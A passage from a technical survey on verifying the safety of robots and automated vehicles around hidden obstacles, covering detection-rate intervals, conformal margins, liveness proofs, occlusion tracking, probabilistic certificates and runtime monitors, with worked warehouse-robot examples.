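with probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the collected data, where the two limits come from the model checker. To see why, suppose that every interval contains all the true detection rates in its bin. Whatever state the real car is in, its chance of detecting the obstacle is then one that the model permits. The model also includes every state that the car could reach next, because the part describing the car and its controller is an over-approximation. The real system's behaviour is therefore among the combinations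 that the model checker searches, and its probability of safety cannot lie outside the computed limits. The probability that any of the intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, which is $\alpha$.

The proof assumes that $\delta_s$ is at least as large as the true change in the detection rate within the bin. Cleaveland and colleagues don't prove this for real detectors, but they report that it largely held in their experiments.

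### Two tests with an emergency brake

In both experiments, a car approaches a stationary obstacle. While the car detects the obstacle, it brakes lightly or fully, depending on its speed and distance. If the detector misses the obstacle at one step, the brakes release. Coming within 5 m of the obstacle counts as a collision.

The first experiment used a formula in place of the detector, so the researchers knew the true detection rates. The chance of detection rose from 18% at 50 m to 95% at 5 m. For a car starting 50 m away at 20 m/s, the computed interval contained the simulated safety probability at every bin width tested. Without the third step, the intervals failed unless the bins were very narrow, and using single rates without confidence intervals did similarly poorly. The full method can be very cautious when the bins are wide. In one test, 70% of the calculated widening was still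 enough.

The second experiment used YOLO11, a widely used object detector, in the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers recorded 500 runs towards a parked red Toyota Prius at 6 m/s, which produced 181,000 images with known distances. They then tested the braking system in 500 runs starting 50 m away at 20 m/s. Of these, 330 ended in a crash, so the true collision probability was probably between 0.62 and 0.70.

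The intervals from the full method were consistent with this result at every bin width, while those based on single rates never were. A model that took its intervals directly from the logistic curve worked in the first experiment, where the true rates followed such a curve, but failed in CARLA when the bins were narrow.

The braking system was clearly unsafe, so the experiment tests the method's accuracy but does not show that the method can certify a safe system. For a system that crashes once in a million approaches, an interval even one percentage point wide would be far too large. The images for the model and the runs that tested it also used the same simulator and parked car.

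### What more data cannot correct

The number of images overstates how much evidence there is. The 181,000 images from 500 runs amount to about nine per run in each 5 m bin. At 6 m/s the car crosses a bin in less than a second, so these nine images look almost the same, and the detector may well succeed or fail on all of them together. In that case a bin contains about 500 independent samples instead of 4,300, and its confidence interval should be about three times as wide. The Clopper–Pearson calculation does not account for this because it assumes that the samples are independent.

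A more serious limitation is that each detection in the model depends only on the current state. For the emergency brake, this state is the car's distance and speed. It does not include whether a lorry is hiding the obstacle, or whether the detector missed the same obstacle a moment ago.

In the earlier example with the hidden tenth, collecting more data would narrow the intervals around the averages of 0.36 and 0.63. The computed chance of missing a person would then settle at 0.013, with high stated confidence, while the true value remained 0.105. If the data contained only people in open view, the result would be 0.006, 18 times too low.

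Hidden people are better modelled by adding a variable that records whether the person is hidden than by widening the intervals. For an interval to cover someone who stays hidden, the lower limit of the detection rate would have to be close to zero at every step. The model checker would then combine the worst rate at every step and report that the robot might miss everyone. With the added variable, the chance of missing someone is 0.105. Intervals can still help with this version of the model. For instance, if the engineer knows only that between 5% and 15% of people are hidden, the chance of missing someone lies between about 0.06 and 0.16.

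### Counting rooms instead of images

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) avoids assuming that looks are independent by testing the detector on whole rooms. A room counts as a failure if the detector makes an error from even one of the positions checked. Ten misses of the same chair therefore count as one failure, so it doesn't matter whether the misses are correlated.

Their detector draws boxes around obstacles, and the method enlarges every box by a fixed margin. To find the margin, they simulated 400 rooms containing between one and five chairs and ran the detector from 2,000 positions. For room $i$, the score is the smallest enlargement that makes the boxes cover all the chairs from every position:

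$$U_i=\min\{\,q\ :\ A_i\subseteq B_{s,i}+\Delta_q\ \text{ for every position } s\,\}.$$

Here $A_i$ is the space the chairs occupy, $B_{s,i}$ is the space inside the boxes drawn from position $s$, and $\Delta_q$ enlarges each box by $q$ on every side. If the detector completely misses a chair, only a neighbouring box enlarged far enough can cover it.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the ranking of past scores to bound the next one. If the rooms are independent samples from the same distribution, a new room's score is equally likely to fall at any rank among the others. A margin large enough for slightly more than 85% of the 400 rooms will therefore be large enough for at least 85% of new rooms, with 99% confidence over the sampling of the calibration data. The margin was 0.75 m, which turns a chair half a metre wide into an obstacle 2 m wide.

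The robot would have trouble finding a way through obstacles this large, so the software combines views from different positions. It treats a point as occupied only if every view so far has placed it inside a box. This would be risky if the guarantee covered only single images, because one miss could remove a real chair from the map. It is safe here because the guarantee is that, in at least 85% of rooms, the enlarged boxes cover the chairs from all positions at once.

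Dixit and colleagues compared this room-based method with one that calibrates the margin on the average error over positions, which gave a margin of only 5 cm. In 100 new simulated rooms, the average-based method classified part of a chair as free space in 54% of rooms and led to collisions in 14%. The room-based method did neither. Changing the planner's settings made the robot visit different positions, and the average-based method then misclassified space in 64% of rooms, compared with 2% for the room-based one.

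They also tested both methods on a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs. The robot stayed safe in 90% of trials with the room-based margin of 73 cm, but collided in half of the trials with the average-based margin of 2 cm. The calibration came from simulation, so the result also suggests that the simulated rooms were similar enough to the real ones.

The guarantee covers only the objects in view. When Dixit and colleagues calculate the scores, they leave out any chair that the robot cannot see from the position in question. Otherwise, a chair hidden behind a cupboard would require an enormous margin even though the detector had made no mistake. The planner handles occlusion by keeping the robot within space known to be free and rejecting any movement that would later force the robot to leave that space.

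This division works for chairs because hidden chairs don't move. For people at the warehouse corner, the planner would need growing regions like those of Bouraine and colleagues or *OcclusionCBF*, and the detector's guarantee would need new calibration data that includes moving people.

A failure rate of up to 15% of rooms is also far too high for a robot that works among people. Lowering it to 0.1% with the same 99% confidence would take about 4,600 independent sample rooms. The margin would have to be large enough for the worst of those rooms, and a single room with a badly missed person could make the margin so large that the robot couldn't move.

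## The cost of assuming the worst about hidden space

A conservative method rejects some actions that would have been safe. Suppose the cross-aisle behind the warehouse shelf is empty. The robot could pass the corner at 2 m/s, but a verifier that allows for a hidden person may approve only 1 m/s. In the notation used earlier, if $w^*$ is the actual world, the robot loses the plans in

$$\text{Safe}(w^*)\setminus \text{Ver}(O),$$

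which are safe in reality but not verified. The larger this set, the more conservative the method. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because the robot cannot observe $w^*$ completely. The rest depends on the method, which may use sets that are larger than necessary, forget what the sensors saw a second ago, or ignore what they will see a second from now.

Assuming the worst about hidden space most often makes a robot slow down needlessly. If it brakes from 2 m/s to 1 m/s at a corner, covers 4 m at the lower speed and accelerates again, it loses about 2.4 s, or 20 minutes over 500 corners. It may also brake abruptly when its planner ignores hidden space and a separate safety check intervenes late. In the worst case, the robot never reaches its goal. In simulations from *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (Zhang and Fisac, 2021), a car using a conventional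 set-based method stopped in front of a partly hidden junction every time and did not go on.

### Proving that the robot gets there

A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies every safety property discussed so far. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also prove liveness properties, which hold if something good eventually happens, such as the robot reaching its destination.

A robot can get stuck under the passive safety test of Mitsch and colleagues. Even at zero speed, the test requires a distance of $(A/b+1)(A\varepsilon^2/2+\varepsilon V)$, because the robot may speed up and a person may approach before the next decision. For the warehouse robot this is 0.48 m, so it cannot set off if someone could be hidden closer than that. Mitsch and colleagues also calculate speeds for a robot that accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s, among obstacles moving at up to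 2 m/s. This robot may travel at 0.61 m/s when the nearest obstacle is 1.25 m away, as in a corridor, but may not move at all when it is 0.25 m away, as in a doorway.

The simplest liveness theorem concerns a robot on a straight line with no obstacles. It has to stop within a distance $\Delta_g$ of a waypoint $p_g$:

$$\langle \text{program}\rangle\,(p_g-\Delta_g<p_r)\ \wedge\ [\text{program}]\,(p_r<p_g+\Delta_g).$$

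At least one run enters the goal region, and no run overshoots it. The robot must approach at a speed $V_g$ low enough to stop inside the region, which requires $V_g\varepsilon+V_g^2/2b<2\Delta_g$. At 1 m/s, the warehouse robot needs a goal region longer than 0.45 m.

This theorem shows only that the robot can arrive, since the runs also include one in which it never sets off. A stronger version makes the controller accelerate fully whenever it can do so without reaching the goal region too fast. Every run then arrives by any deadline longer than

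$$\frac{V_g-v_r}{A}+\frac{p_g-\Delta_g-p_r}{V_g}+\frac{V_g}{b}+\varepsilon.$$

The terms allow for accelerating, driving, stopping and reacting. If the goal region begins 10 m away and the robot starts from rest, the total is 11.7 s.

Other people make liveness harder to prove, because someone could block the robot forever. Mitsch and colleagues prove that a robot can get past a crossing if the obstacle keeps moving at a minimum speed $V_{\min}$ and never turns back. Suppose a person 3 m from the crossing point walks towards it at 0.5 m/s or faster, while the robot waits 2 m away. The person passes the crossing point within 6 s, and the robot then needs at most another 2.2 s to react and reach it.

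Neither theorem covers the blind corner, because the first has no obstacles and the controller in the second uses the obstacle's actual position. A hypothetical person behind the shelf also has no minimum speed. As long as the edge of the cross-aisle is hidden, the model allows for someone standing there, about to step out, so waiting doesn't help. To make progress, the robot needs either a safe speed above zero at the corner or more information about the hidden space.

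### Remembering what was empty

One source of information is what the sensors saw a moment ago. In the third junction simulation of Orzechowski and colleagues, the car slowed for a lane that had been partly in view just before, because each prediction started from the latest view alone. With memory, the software keeps a set $H_t$ of all the states that hidden road users could be in, and updates it after every look:

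$$H_{t+\Delta t}=\text{Reach}(H_t,\Delta t)\setminus \text{View}_{t+\Delta t}.$$

One rule for updating the set of states that hidden road users might occupy is to add every state they could have reached since the last observation, then remove the states now in view. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* uses this rule and also adds states for visible road users who may have moved out of sight. The rule is the continuous counterpart of the one Fu and Topcu use for finite models.

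Suppose the robot sees that the first 3 m of the cross-aisle are empty, and then a pallet truck blocks its view. People walk at no more than 1.5 m/s, no door opens into that stretch, and the robot needs 0.8 s to clear the junction.

| Time since the view was lost | Nearest possible person | Earliest arrival at the junction | May the robot cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.0 m | after 2.0 s | yes |
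| 0.5 s | 2.25 m | after 1.5 s | yes |
| 1.0 s | 1.5 m | after 1.0 s | yes |
| 1.5 s | 0.75 m | after 0.5 s | no |
| 2.0 s | 0 m | at once | no |

Memory gives the robot 1.2 s to start crossing after the truck parks. Without it, the robot could not cross at all. If people may move at 3 m/s, the 1.2 s falls to 0.2 s. Memory therefore helps most with brief occlusions, such as a passing vehicle, and hardly helps when a shelf has always hidden the same area of floor.

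Remembering earlier observations can also lower the speed the software has to assume for a hidden vehicle. Suppose a parked lorry hides 5 m of a one-way lane, and the software has watched both ends for a minute without seeing anyone drive in. Any vehicle in the hidden stretch must have been almost stationary at some point. If it accelerates at no more than 4 m/s², it can come out at only about 6.3 m/s, even where the speed limit is 15 m/s. Zhang and Fisac use a speed bound of this kind, based on the length of the hidden stretch and earlier observations.

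*Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) compares a planner with and without an occlusion tracker at a simulated junction with one hidden vehicle. The assumed top speed for hidden vehicles was 4.44 m/s, and the actual vehicle drove at 4.2 m/s. Both versions behaved identically for the first 8 s. The planner with the tracker then let the hidden vehicle pass before driving on, while the other kept its original speed because it did not account for the hidden vehicle. The comparison shows the benefit of accounting for hidden vehicles but does not measure how much time the tracker's memory saves over a method that assumes the worst afresh at every step.

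Memory keeps the worst-case guarantee, but it prolongs the effect of a missed detection. If the detector misses someone in the first 3 m of the cross-aisle, the software removes that person from $H_t$. Without memory, the software would assume someone could be there again as soon as the truck blocked the view, but with memory it treats that person's spot as empty for up to two more seconds.

### Slowing down before the check has to act

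Contingency planning addresses abrupt braking. The tree planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* optimises for the road it expects and keeps a fallback ready for anything else. Its objective adds up

$$j(t)^2+\lambda\,\big(v(t)-v_{\text{des}}\big)^2$$

over the journey, where $j$ is the jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed and $\lambda$ sets the balance between comfort and speed.

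In the road-crest simulation described earlier, the safety check alone made the car brake hard after about 2 s, while the tree planner slowed it down in advance. At first the car can see as far as a point 50 m ahead and needs 22.4 m to stop, so it reaches the last point from which it can still stop in time after 27.6 m, or just under 2 s. A planner that does not anticipate the check keeps the car at full speed until then, and the car must brake at its maximum of 5 m/s².

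After the car has travelled 35 m, its view has shrunk to 15 m, and it can continue safely at about 11.3 m/s. Braking gently from the start, at about 1 m/s², slows the car to that speed in time, and it reaches the 35 m point only about a quarter of a second later than with late, hard braking. The paper plots speed and acceleration for each planner it compares but gives no travel times.

Contingency planning keeps the worst-case guarantee because the planner uses only trajectories that end with a safe fallback. It does not raise the speed at which the car may pass the crest, so the car still has to slow down, but it does so without a jolt. Contingency planning also needs more computation, since with the published settings the planner generates up to about 16,500 short pieces of trajectory every 0.2 s. The planner tries only a sample of possible trajectories, so it may miss the best one.

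### Moving to see more

At the warehouse corner, the robot can improve its view by moving away from the shelf. When the scanner is $w$ metres from the shelf's face and $d$ metres short of its end, it can see $w/d$ metres into the cross-aisle. From 2 m short of the end, moving from 1 m to 2 m away from the face doubles the view from 0.5 m to 1 m. If the robot drives at 2 m/s and brakes after a 0.2 s reaction time, then in the tightest position it now stops 3.4 m from the nearest place where someone could have been hidden, up from 1.98 m. Moving to see more is called active perception, and Zhang and Fisac work out when a vehicle can rely on it safely.

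They model the encounter as a game between the car and a hidden road user who is trying to hit it. At first, the hidden player can see the car but the car cannot see the hidden player. Once the hidden player comes into view, both can respond to each other. The danger zone $D(t)$ contains every state of the other player from which the car could no longer avoid a collision, even if it saw the other player immediately. The hidden set $H(t)$ contains every state the other player could have reached without being seen. The car can stay safe exactly when it has a path that avoids all known obstacles and satisfies

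$$H(t)\cap D(t)=\emptyset\quad\text{at all times } t\ge 0.$$

Zhang and Fisac's check is less demanding than that of Orzechowski and colleagues. Orzechowski and colleagues fix the fail-safe manoeuvre before any hidden vehicle appears, so it has to work against every possible one. Zhang and Fisac let the car choose its response after it has seen the other vehicle. The car might brake for a vehicle that appears early and accelerate ahead of one that appears late, although neither response would be safe in both cases.

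A test of this method in the CARLA driving simulator used a T-junction where parked trucks hid part of the oncoming traffic. The automated car started 60 m from the junction, and the speed limit was 15 m/s. In one run, another car came into view after the automated car had driven 52 m. The automated car could still have stopped, but it accelerated through because the other car was outside the danger zone. In another run, a car appeared after 45 m. Accelerating would have been unsafe, so the automated car stopped and went on once the junction was clear. With the conventional method, the automated car never entered the junction, because a hidden car at the speed limit could travel 45 m within the 3 s planning horizon and the prediction did not allow for the automated car seeing it on the way.

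The car also drove faster over a blind summit than it did with the conventional method. In a third simulation, it followed a slow truck that blocked its view of oncoming traffic, and dropped back to see past the truck before overtaking. The planner has no explicit reward for seeing more, but a better view can open up a faster route later, so a planner that looks far enough ahead tends to choose plans that improve the view.

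The worst-case guarantee still holds when the planner predicts what it will see, because the software rechecks the hidden set using the current observation before each step. A wrong prediction therefore delays the car but doesn't make it unsafe. Solving the game exactly is usually too slow, so Zhang and Fisac simplify the model of the car's motion and overestimate the danger zone.

The theorem covers only one hidden road user, and the car must still avoid the whole reachable set of any others. The guarantee also assumes that the car detects the other vehicle as soon as it comes into view, since the safe response starts at that moment. Passengers may still feel the braking, because the simulated car could brake at up to 8 m/s².

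### Using someone else's view

A vehicle or roadside camera on the other side of an obstruction may already see the hidden person. Narri, Glunt and colleagues, in *Shared Situational Awareness using Hybrid Zonotopes with Confidence Metric*, combine such reports. Each unit sends a region that should contain the pedestrian. Software then predicts where the pedestrian could have moved since that unit's last estimate and takes the overlap with the new report:

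$$\bar X_t=\hat X_t\cap X_t,\qquad c_t=\frac{\text{vol}(\bar X_t)}{\text{vol}(\hat X_t)}.$$

Here $X_t$ is the reported region, $\hat X_t$ is the predicted one and $\bar X_t$ is the new estimate. The confidence $c_t$ is the share of the predicted region that remains after the overlap.

When a message is lost, the software uses the predicted region as the estimate. If pedestrians walk at up to 1.5 m/s and messages arrive every 0.1 s, the region grows by 15 cm in each direction with every lost message, and by 3 m after two seconds without messages. The vehicle therefore returns gradually to worst-case assumptions when it loses the connection. Yet the confidence value $c_t$ is 1, because the estimate equals the prediction when there is no new report. The value therefore measures agreement with the earlier prediction, not the probability that the pedestrian is there.

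A false report is harder to handle. If one camera places the pedestrian 3 m from their true position, its region may not overlap the other units' regions. A method that keeps only the overlap then produces an empty set and loses the pedestrian. Narri and colleagues instead keep every estimated region and store the result as a hybrid zonotope, a mathematical description that can represent several separate regions as a single set. Each point gets the sum of the confidences of the regions that contain it, divided by the number of units. In one example, two units had confidences of 0.68 and 0.80. Points in both regions scored 0.74, and points in only one scored 0.34 or 0.40.

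A planner that avoids the whole combined set is safe if at least one unit's region contains the pedestrian. A planner that reacts only above a confidence threshold may ignore a correct report. For example, a person detected by only one of three units can never score above 1/3. In a simulation by Narri and colleagues, a car 15 m from the crossing cut its speed by about 5% per step when confidence was below 0.5, and by half when it was 0.8 or more. The car stopped before the crossing in all three simulated cases, including one where a roadside unit always reported the wrong position. The researchers describe this controller as only an example, without a rigorous safety guarantee.

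The researchers also recorded data on a test track belonging to the truck maker Scania, where a parked van hid a pedestrian from one truck, while a second truck and a camera on a 7 m pole could see the pedestrian. They then replayed the recordings with a simulated truck. When the second truck first reported the pedestrian, its confidence was 0.01 and the camera's was 0.90. Both later reached 0.88. Each update took 0.094 s on average, just under the 0.1 s between the trucks' messages.

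The method assumes that there is exactly one pedestrian, whom other units have already detected. A report that someone is at one spot does not show that the rest of the hidden area is empty. For the warehouse robot to keep its speed at the corner, a ceiling camera would have to report which parts of the cross-aisle it had checked and found empty. If the camera missed someone, the robot would treat an occupied place as empty.

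### Limiting the probability of a collision

Wang, Jia and colleagues, in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, give up the worst-case guarantee. They let the car act as long as the probability of staying safe is at least $1-\epsilon$, where the designer chooses the tolerated risk $\epsilon$. (This is a different quantity from the reaction time $\varepsilon$.)

Conventional safe controllers use an invariant set, a set of safe states that the vehicle never leaves. Checking whether the vehicle is still in the set requires knowing where the hidden pedestrian is. Wang and colleagues instead keep a probability above a threshold, which they call probabilistic invariance. Let $\Psi$ be the probability of staying safe for the next few seconds, given what the car has observed. Its expected rate of change must satisfy

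$$\mathcal{A}\Psi\ \ge\ -\eta\,\big(\Psi-(1-\epsilon)\big),\qquad 0<\eta<1.$$

With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.2$, a car whose $\Psi$ is 0.95 may let it fall by at most 0.01 per second. At 0.90 it may not let it fall at all, and at 0.85 it has to raise it by at least 0.01 per second. Averaging the condition over everything that might happen gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi_{k+1}]-(1-\epsilon)\ \ge\ (1-\eta\Delta t)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\Psi_k]-(1-\epsilon)\big).$$

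If the average starts at or above the threshold, it therefore stays there.

To use this condition, Wang and colleagues simulate many approaches in advance and store $\Psi$ in a table of positions and speeds. In these runs, the car cruises until a pedestrian is visible and then brakes. While driving, the car follows its normal controller if $\Psi$ is high enough. Otherwise, it chooses the acceleration $u$ closest to the normal one that satisfies

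$$\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial v}\,u+\frac{\partial\Psi}{\partial p}\,v\ \ge\ -\eta\,\big(\Psi-(1-\epsilon)\big),$$

where $p$ is its position and $v$ its speed. A computer can solve this quickly because the condition is linear in $u$. In a typical run, the car slowed down on the approach and accelerated once it had passed a critical point.

In the CARLA tests, a parked truck hid pedestrians who crossed the road at 1 m/s after random waiting times. The researchers compared six controllers from five combinations of starting distance and speed, with 50 trials each. Averaging their published results over the five combinations gives:

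| Controller | Trials without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic certificate | 99.2% | 21.6 s |
| Brakes briefly whenever the estimated risk is above zero | 99.2% | 37.7 s |
| Always stops at the crossing | 96.0% | 29.9 s |
| Avoids the reachable set of hidden pedestrians | 89.2% | 33.6 s |
| Cruise control | 80.0% | 17.7 s |
| TransFuser, a trained neural network | 62.6% | 22.6 s |

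The probabilistic controller was as safe as the most cautious one and much faster. This does not show that it is safer than a proved worst-case method, because the comparison did not include one that worked as intended. The controller labelled "worst-case" in the paper is the simple braking rule in the second row. The reachable-set controller collided, which Wang and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate model of the car's motion. The pedestrians also appeared with the same probabilities that the researchers used to build the table, so the certificate's main assumption was true by design.

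The tests used an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 or 0.1. A warehouse robot that passed 200 corners a day with a risk of 0.05 at each could have ten collisions a day and still meet its specification. A limit of one in a million would be more acceptable but hard to establish, because showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below it would take about three million simulated runs without a collision for each entry in the table.

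### Bounds or probabilities

The remedies differ in whether they keep the worst-case guarantee:

| Remedy | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|
| Memory | kept, if earlier looks missed nobody |
| Contingency planning | kept |
| Active perception | kept, with a flexible response to one hidden road user at a time |
| Shared sensing | kept only if the reports cover everyone hidden and the planner avoids every reported region |
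| Probabilistic certificate | replaced by a limit on the average risk |

Researchers disagree about whether replacing a worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one is justified, partly because they disagree about what a designer can know about hidden people. A worst-case method needs only an upper limit on their speed, and a single measurement can prove that limit wrong. A probabilistic method also needs an estimate of how often people appear, which varies. If someone is behind the shelf on 2% of approaches and the robot would hit them half the time, the risk is 1% per approach. If someone is there on 20% of approaches during a shift change, the risk rises to 10%, even though the robot behaves the same way.

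Assuming a maximum pedestrian speed high enough to cover everyone may make a robot too slow to be useful. The highest pedestrian speed to which Koschi and Althoff's software adjusted was 6.78 m/s. With that limit and a sensing range of 4 m, the warehouse robot could drive at only 0.7 m/s, compared with 2.4 m/s under a limit of 1.5 m/s. Designers therefore choose lower limits and accept that a few people will exceed them, which is a judgement about probability. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed maximum speed comes from a statistical range that covers most obstacles, their proof guarantees safety only with a certain probability.

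Methods also differ in how much weight they give to people who are unlikely to be there. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), which infers hidden vehicles partly from how visible ones behave, assigns a low prior probability to a hidden vehicle to avoid overly cautious driving. This is reasonable if one appears once in ten thousand junctions, since slowing at all the others has drawbacks too. But a low prior gives the least protection where people appear rarely and unexpectedly. The robot cannot correct the prior by looking at the obstruction, because detecting nothing in a hidden place gives no information about whether anyone is there.

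Wang and colleagues also argue that the worst-case approach may leave the car with no safe way forward until it has seen the whole hidden area. The strongest counterargument is Zhang and Fisac's junction example, where the car got through with its worst-case guarantee intact once the method accounted for what the car would see on the way. Probabilities therefore seem necessary partly because some worst-case methods are more cautious than they need to be. But at a corner where the car sees the hidden area too late to respond, it still has to crawl or accept some risk.

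The two kinds of guarantee also protect people differently. A worst-case proof covers every encounter that satisfies its assumptions. The theorem of Wang and colleagues limits the average over all encounters, so a robot could meet the limit and still be dangerous to someone who works beside one particular corner, provided it was safe enough at the others.

A designer can also combine the two. If a proof rules out collisions whenever its assumptions hold, then

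$$P(\text{collision})\ \le\ P(\text{some assumption fails}).$$

Suppose someone steps out on one approach in 50, and one such person in 1,000 exceeds the assumed speed. If speed is the only assumption that can fail, the risk is at most one in 50,000 per approach. The calculation requires only an estimate of how often someone steps out faster than assumed, not a model of how the robot and the person move. A complete estimate would also have to include missed detections, worn brakes and every other way the assumptions could fail.

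## Checking the assumptions about sight while the robot operates

If a collision can happen only when an assumption fails, a robot that detects the failure early enough can still slow down or stop. The methods described so far use different models, but most share five assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Can the robot notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The software computes the visible region correctly | Floor that no sensor can see counts as empty | Sometimes, if expected echoes fail to arrive |
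| The detector reports everyone in the visible region | A person in plain view is missing from the proof | Not from the same data |
| Hidden people keep to the assumed top speed | Someone may reach the robot before it stops | Only once the person is in view |
| The map is right | The software expects nobody to come out of an unmapped doorway | Only when someone does |
| The brakes perform as assumed | The robot needs more room to stop than the proof allows | Only while braking |

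Some methods need fewer assumptions. Bouraine and colleagues' method, for example, needs no map of lanes or doorways, and the probabilistic models replace the assumption of perfect detection with a detection rate. But every method requires information about which part of the surroundings the robot's sensors cover.

### A robot that drives into dust

Suppose engineers have cleared the warehouse robot to drive at 2.4 m/s, the limit calculated earlier for a sensing range of 4 m and people walking at up to 1.5 m/s. A sack splits and fills the aisle with dust, so the scanner detects people only within 2 m. The safe speed for that range is 1.3 m/s, but the software still uses the 4 m range, so the robot does not slow down.

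A person walking towards the robot comes into view 2 m away. The gap shrinks by 0.78 m before the robot starts braking at 2 m/s². About a third of a second later, the robot hits the person while still moving at 1.7 m/s. The brakes worked, the person kept to the speed limit, and the detector reported the person as soon as the scanner received an echo. Passive safety failed only because the software overestimated the scanner's range.

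The robot would not hit a stationary pallet in the same dust. It needs 1.92 m to react and stop from 2.4 m/s, so it would halt 8 cm short of the pallet. An engineer who tested the robot in dust using only pallets would miss the problem.

The physics also makes the danger hard for people to judge. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset, simulates the effect of fog on a laser scanner with the formula

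$$P_{\text{rec}}\ \propto\ P_{\text{emit}}\,e^{-2\alpha R},$$

where $P_{\text{emit}}$ and $P_{\text{rec}}$ are the emitted and received power, $R$ is the distance to the object and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. The factor 2 is there because the light travels out and back. The dataset defines visibility as the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air, so $e^{-\alpha R}=0.05$ at that distance. Because the laser light crosses the fog twice, its echo from there has only 0.25% of its clear-air strength. In the densest of the dataset's three fogs, that distance is about 50 m.

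Suppose the warehouse scanner can detect dark clothing up to 4 m away in clean air. Echoes weaken with the square of the distance, so the same clothing at 2 m returns four times as much light. Dust that absorbs or scatters three quarters of the light over the round trip to 2 m therefore halves the range. If the dust weakens visible light equally, visibility is still about 8.6 m, and a worker might not think the aisle dangerous. A scanner that can detect the same clothing up to 25 m away in clean air would have its range cut to 2 m only when visibility fell to about 2.4 m.

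Fog can also produce false obstacles. In the *FogDrive* simulation, when the light scattered back by the fog is stronger than the echo from an object, the scanner registers a point nearer than the object. A robot that brakes for such a point loses time, but its operators can see that something is wrong. Missing echoes are more dangerous, because software may take them to mean that the floor is clear.

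In a narrow aisle, the robot could detect a loss of sensor range by checking for landmarks. If the map shows shelf posts 3 m ahead but the sensor no longer picks up their echoes, its range has probably shrunk. In an open hall, there may be no landmarks within 4 m to check for.

### Turning a proof into a monitor

Mitsch and colleagues describe a method, ModelPlex, for checking the real robot against the verified model while the robot drives. A monitor compares the previous and current sampled values of each variable and tests whether the model allows the change. The variables include the robot's position, speed, acceleration and heading, and the position of the obstacle. If the model does not allow the change, the monitor starts a fail-safe action such as stopping. The samples need not be evenly spaced, as long as the gap between them never exceeds $\varepsilon$.

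The model itself is unsuitable for fast checks on a robot, because it contains open choices and differential equations. The theorem prover KeYmaera X therefore derives arithmetic conditions from it in advance, with a proof that they are correct. For passive safety, the conditions on the controller's decisions have the structure

$$mon_o\ \wedge\ mon_{dyn}\ \wedge\ (mon_b\ \vee\ mon_s\ \vee\ mon_a).$$

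- $mon_o$ requires the obstacle's measured speed to stay within the assumed maximum $V$.
- $mon_{dyn}$ checks the model's limits on the motion, such as the longest time between decisions, and that the controller has reset its clock.
- $mon_b$ accepts full braking, provided the controller changes nothing else.
- $mon_s$ accepts staying put if the robot has already stopped.
- $mon_a$ accepts a new acceleration and curve if the obstacle is far enough away, the acceleration is within the robot's limits and the steering fits its speed.

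Suppose the robot is moving at 2 m/s and its planner commands an acceleration of 1 m/s² while a person is 3.4 m away. Passive safety requires more than 3.58 m, so $mon_a$ fails. The robot is neither braking nor stationary, so the other two options also fail, and the monitor stops the robot. As in the Simplex architecture, safety doesn't depend on the planner being free of bugs.

A monitor can also check the assumption about speed, but measurement errors complicate the test. If a person's measured position moves by 0.4 m in 0.2 s, their measured speed is 2 m/s, above the assumed maximum of 1.5 m/s. If each measured position may be wrong by 5 cm, though, a person walking at 1.5 m/s can produce the same reading. Raising the alarm threshold to 2 m/s avoids such false alarms, but someone moving at 2.5 m/s may then pass the test, so the designer would have to use 2.5 m/s in the proof.

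The monitor can detect weak brakes, but it responds by applying those same brakes. After 0.2 s of braking from 2 m/s, the robot should be moving at 1.6 m/s. If the wheel sensors measure 1.8 m/s, the brakes are delivering only half the assumed deceleration. The robot then needs 2 m to stop instead of 1 m, and a person could walk 3 m towards it while it brakes instead of 1.5 m. A brake test on an empty stretch of floor at the start of each shift would find the fault before anyone was in danger.

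### Why the monitor cannot observe a missed person

All these conditions apply to measured values. If the detector misses a person 1 m ahead, the monitor may use the position of a shelf 6 m away as the obstacle position. Its data are then the same as in an empty aisle, so it accepts the command to accelerate, as it would there. The monitor can establish that the recorded motion fits the model, but not that the record includes everyone nearby. The same limitation applies in the dust, where the person 3 m away produces no data.

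Further information has to come from another source, such as a different kind of sensor. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) addresses dust and other airborne obscurants by adapting a robot's localisation to the reliability of its laser scanner. However, localisation only estimates the robot's own position, so a robot can localise itself precisely and still fail to detect a person in front of it.

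Software could also check where newly detected people appear. The previous section described a set $H_t$ of all the places where hidden people could be. If the assumptions hold, anyone who comes into view must have been in that set. In the dust example, the robot first detects the person 2 m away. At 1.5 m/s, the person was, 0.2 s earlier, at most 2.3 m from the robot's present position. The software had assumed a clear view to about 3.5 m from that position, so the person has appeared on floor it had treated as empty.

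This check comes too late to prevent the collision with that person, but the robot can use a shorter range from then on. The check would also reveal a detector that overlooks someone for several seconds before finding them, though it cannot reveal a person the detector never finds.

### Estimating a sensor's range

A robot that could measure how far it can currently see could put that value into the speed formula and slow down as the dust thickened, without waiting for someone to appear. Researchers have recently proposed several ways to estimate visibility, but the published error figures are hard to convert into a safe range.

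*Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) estimates two quantities from a pair of cameras. One is $\beta$, which measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre, and the other is $A$, the brightness of the fog itself. In two baseline methods that the paper tests, overestimating $A$ goes together with underestimating $\beta$. The usual formula for the observed brightness of an object explains the connection:

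$$I = J e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

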